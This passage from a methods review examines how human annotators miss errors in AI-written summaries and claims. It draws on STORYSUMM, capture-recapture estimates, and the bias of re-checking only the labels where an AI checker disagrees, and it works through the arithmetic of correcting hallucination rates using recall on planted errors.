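Missed errors can also undermine the correction for AI judges. Lee and colleagues estimate a judge's error rates by comparing it with human labels, which they treat as the truth. Suppose ten of 100 claims are false, an AI judge flags exactly those ten, and human annotators flag only six of them. The judge's other four flags then count as false alarms among 94 supposedly true claims, a rate of 4.3%. The formula changes the judge's accurate estimate of 10% to (0.10 − 0.043) / (1 − 0.043), or 6%. This matches the annotators' figure, so the correction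 makes the estimate worse when the annotators are less accurate than the judge. Planted errors avoid this problem because researchers already know where they are.

### Errors missed by annotators who agreed

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) showed in *STORYSUMM* how many natural errors a carefully labelled dataset can miss. They collected 32 short stories from Reddit and had AI models write three summaries of each. The 96 summaries were short, averaging 139 words, and readers could check them against the full stories, which averaged 767 words.

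In a preliminary comparison, the share of summaries rated faithful to the story depended on who read them. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 97% faithful. Freelancers from Upwork, another marketplace, rated 64% faithful, and the researchers rated 45%.

For the main labels, three Upwork annotators judged every sentence of every summary. A summary counted as faulty if at least two of them marked the same sentence as unfaithful. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). By their labels, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful. Researchers would normally accept labels like these as a gold standard.

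Subbiah and colleagues then had two other groups read the same summaries. Three of the researchers, acting as experts, judged each summary as a whole. All three initially agreed on only 46% of the summaries, and they discussed the others until they agreed. Three new Upwork workers judged the summaries after reading a list of possible errors that GPT-4 had suggested, some of which were wrong.

The researchers accepted every fault the annotators or experts found, but accepted faults from the AI-assisted readers only after reviewing them. Once they pooled these faults, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful.

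| Readers | Summaries flagged | Faulty summaries found (of 60) | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators, sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 58% |
| Experts | 43 | 43 | 72% |
| AI-assisted readers | 65 | 50 | 83% |

(The AI-assisted figures follow from the published percentages.)

Subbiah and colleagues write that the annotators found two thirds of the errors, but in their results the annotators identified 35 of the 60 faulty summaries, or 58%. The larger figure may refer to individual errors, since one summary can contain several.

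Many of the missed errors were small. In one story, a man turns a woman down and his husband insults her, but in the summary the same man does both. Only the AI-assisted readers caught this. They caught a larger share of the errors overall, but they also flagged 15 summaries that the researchers judged to be faithful.

The group that agreed most found the fewest faulty summaries. Agreement on separate sentences isn't directly comparable with agreement on whole summaries, but a group can reach a kappa of 0.85 and still miss 42% of the faulty texts.

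Errors missing from the annotators' labels can also lower a good checker's score. By those labels, only 24 of the experts' 43 finds were correct, a precision of 56%. The experts' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on faulty and on faithful summaries, was 68.7%, compared with 67.1% for the best automatic checker. Against the pooled labels, the experts scored 85.8% and the checker 65.3%. This second comparison favors the experts, because the pooled labels included every fault they found, so none of their finds could count as a false alarm. Still, a researcher with only the annotators' labels could have concluded that the checker was about as good as an expert.

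The ranking of older and newer models survived. Separate results for the two groups of summaries imply the following counts:

| | Summaries | Faulty according to annotators | Faulty after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models (such as Claude 2) | 33 | 15 (45%) | 25 (76%) |
| Newer models (such as GPT-4) | 63 | 20 (32%) | 35 (56%) |

The annotators caught similar shares of the older models' faulty summaries (60%) and the newer models' (57%), so the newer models looked better both before and after pooling. But the two groups summarised different stories, which may explain some of the difference between them.

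### Estimating what everyone missed

Even pooled labels may be incomplete. Capture–recapture can estimate how many errors remain. If one reader finds *a* errors, another finds *b* and both find *c* of the same ones, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*. According to *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012), Petersen used the method for fish in 1896 and Lincoln developed it independently for waterfowl in 1930. The 1977 report on software testing described it for two programmers, and the mathematician George Pólya suggested the same calculation for proofreading, as *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) recounts.

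In STORYSUMM, the annotators found 35 faulty summaries and the experts found 43, including 24 that the annotators had also found. The annotators therefore found 56% of the experts' 43. If they also found 56% of all the faulty summaries, the total would be 35 × 43 / 24, or about 63.

Together, the two groups had found 54, so the estimate implies they missed about nine. The AI-assisted readers then found six more, for a total of 60. This is close to the estimate, although the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 54 to 71, because there were so few summaries.

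This estimate is reliable only if the two groups search independently and all errors are equally easy to find. In the earlier example, a reviewer had an 80% chance of catching each of 50 easy errors and a 20% chance of catching each of 50 hard ones. Two such reviewers searching independently would each find 50 errors on average, with 34 in common, giving an estimate of 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, when the true total is 100. In general, if the average chance of catching an error is *m* and the variance of that chance across errors is *v*, the estimate is roughly the true total multiplied by *m*² / (*m*² + *v*).

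Errors that nobody can find don't affect the estimate. Adding 20 of them to this example would raise the true total to 120 but leave both lists, and therefore the estimate, unchanged. When readers share blind spots, the overlap between their lists makes the search look more thorough than it was.

In a letter titled *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, Tierney (1983) warned against a model's assumption that readers are equally likely to catch every misprint. In all of Tierney's examples, that assumption made the estimated number of errors left after four readings too low by a factor of at least 2.5. In one plausible case, with an average detection rate of 90%, the estimate was too low by a factor of 22.

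Lists can also overlap because one source informs the other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which used the method to count workplace deaths in Norway, notes that when police and labour inspectors know about a death, the doctor who examines the body has probably heard about it too. Annotators who discuss a report before marking it would create the same problem.

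*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of disease counts, recommends using at least three sources, because a third can reveal whether the first two depend on each other. STORYSUMM has three (experts, annotators and AI-assisted readers), and their overlaps can be calculated from its published counts. Of the 50 faulty summaries that the AI-assisted readers found, the experts had caught 35 and missed 15. The annotators had caught 20 of those 35 (57%) and nine of those 15 (60%). They were about as likely to catch a faulty summary the experts had missed as one the experts had caught, so there is no sign that the two groups tended to miss the same summaries.

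The test can't rule out faults that all three groups missed. The experts also helped decide which of the AI-assisted finds were real, and they may have rejected some genuine faults they had trouble recognising. But the researchers accepted the annotators' 11 extra finds automatically, so a few of the 60 may not have been faulty.

### Re-checking published labels

Pooling requires several groups to read everything. Re-checking only the cases where an AI disagrees with the existing human label takes less work. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* for four datasets that test whether one short text is consistent with another. Annotators knew which texts to compare, so this was a directed check.

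They sampled 160 examples from each dataset and had four language models label them. Two of the researchers then judged the examples where the models' combined answer differed from the original label, without seeing either answer.

| Dataset | Task | AI disagreed with label | Original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
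| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

The AI was right in 28% to 62% of the disagreements, depending on the dataset. Replacing the human labels with the AI's would therefore have introduced many new mistakes. These figures cover mistakes in both directions, including consistent texts that annotators had marked as inconsistent, so they don't measure annotators' recall.

Correcting the labels changed which systems looked best. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%, and it moved from third to first of nine systems on the main measure. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on uncorrected labels, fell from second to eighth. It may have learned to reproduce the annotators' mistakes, although another model trained on similar data fell only from first to second.

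GPT-4 was also one of the four models used to choose which labels to re-check, which may have helped it. But GPT-4o was not one of the four and improved almost as much, so this can't be the whole explanation unless the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

Huang and colleagues re-checked disagreements between their AI checker, DeepFact-Eval, and the labels in two other sets of short claims. SciFact contains scientific claims labeled using paper abstracts, and Factcheck-Bench contains claims from AI-written answers. The re-check raised the checker's estimated accuracy on SciFact from 84.6% to 94.7%. On Factcheck-Bench, the estimate rose from 82.0% to 93.0%.

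The SciFact figure depends on some generous decisions. The checker disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. Huang and colleagues found that the supplied evidence didn't support the label in 12 of these cases. Experts examined the other 17 without knowing which explanation came from the AI. They couldn't decide on seven, and sided with the checker on four of the remaining ten. The researchers credited the checker with all of the first 12 and about seven of the 17, applying the four-in-ten rate to the whole group. That raised its score from 159 to 178 correct answers.

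But poor evidence for a label doesn't prove that the opposite answer is right. If the checker got credit only for the four cases where an expert sided with it, its accuracy would be 86.7%. Excluding the 12 poorly supported labels and the seven undecided cases would make it 96.4%. The re-check is better evidence that SciFact contains doubtful labels than that the checker is 94.7% accurate.

The Factcheck-Bench figures are inconsistent. A score of 93.0% means that the checker received credit for 22 of its 36 disagreements with the labels. But the paper's appendix attributes 32 of the 36 to probable problems with the labels, which would give 98.0%. Some of the disputed claims are not clearly true or false. One was that China's Olympic success had been "remarkable", which is a matter of opinion. Another was that Lawson was first established in 1975, which is true of the Japanese company but not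 of the American dairy store it was named after.

On a third dataset, ExpertQA, the checker disagreed with 90 of 200 labels on AI-written sentences. Huang and colleagues judged 14 of those sentences impossible to check and gave 30 of the others to experts, who agreed with the checker on 28. The experts could use AI tools, which may have led them to the same answers as the checker.

### Why re-checking disagreements favours the checker

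When researchers re-check only disagreements, a checker's score can rise but never fall. If the checker agrees with an original label that is wrong, nobody re-checks the claim, and the checker's answer still counts as correct.

Re-checking only the disagreements would raise the score of even a checker that guesses at random. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the checker is right half the time by luck. It agrees with half of the labels, so its initial score is 50%. Re-checking the disagreements shows that the label was wrong and the guess right on 5% of all claims, which raises the score to 55%. The checker's true accuracy is still 50%. The new score is too high because the checker also gets credit for another 5% of claims, where it made the same mistake as the label.

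On SciFact, the checker agreed with 159 labels that nobody re-examined. If both the checker and the annotators were wrong on eight of them, the estimated accuracy would fall from 94.7% to 90.4%.

Researchers can remove this built-in advantage by also re-checking a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so the judges don't know which is which. If the judges find that 5% of the sampled agreements are wrong, the researchers can subtract 5% of all the agreements from the checker's score. This still misses errors the judges can't detect.

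### Does recall on planted errors carry over?

A correction based on planted errors assumes that annotators catch natural errors as often as planted ones. Edwards and colleagues put this more generally, saying that error rates must be "transportable" from the test that measured them to the main study. The experiments on code showed that planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than natural ones, so the correction could be biased in either direction.

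They can show how much the answer depends on the assumption. For a reported rate of 7.8%, the corrected rate is:

| | No false alarms | 2% false alarms | 4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% recall | 19.5% | 15.3% | 10.6% |
| 60% recall | 13.0% | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| 80% recall | 9.8% | 7.4% | 5.0% |

If recall on natural errors could be anywhere between 40% and 80%, and the false alarm rate is 2%, the true hallucination rate is between 7.4% and 15.3%. That range is wide, but the uncorrected figure of 7.8% is the true rate only if annotators catch every error and raise no false alarms, or if their misses and false alarms happen to cancel out. Experiments with planted errors give no reason to expect either.

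Correcting the count for each type of error separately can narrow the range. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, of which ten are wrong numbers and 90 are misread studies. The reviewer who catches 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of misread studies would find nine wrong numbers and 27 misread studies. Dividing the total of 36 by the reviewer's 60% recall on an even mix of planted errors gives an estimate of 60. Dividing each count by the recall for its own type gives 9/0.9 + 27/0.3, or 100.

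This requires enough planted errors of every type, and it can't account for types that the experimenters never thought to plant. Recall may also fall when errors are rare, as it did among the students sorting blood cells. If annotators were more vigilant during the test than in their ordinary work, the measured recall would be too high and the corrected hallucination rate would still be too low.
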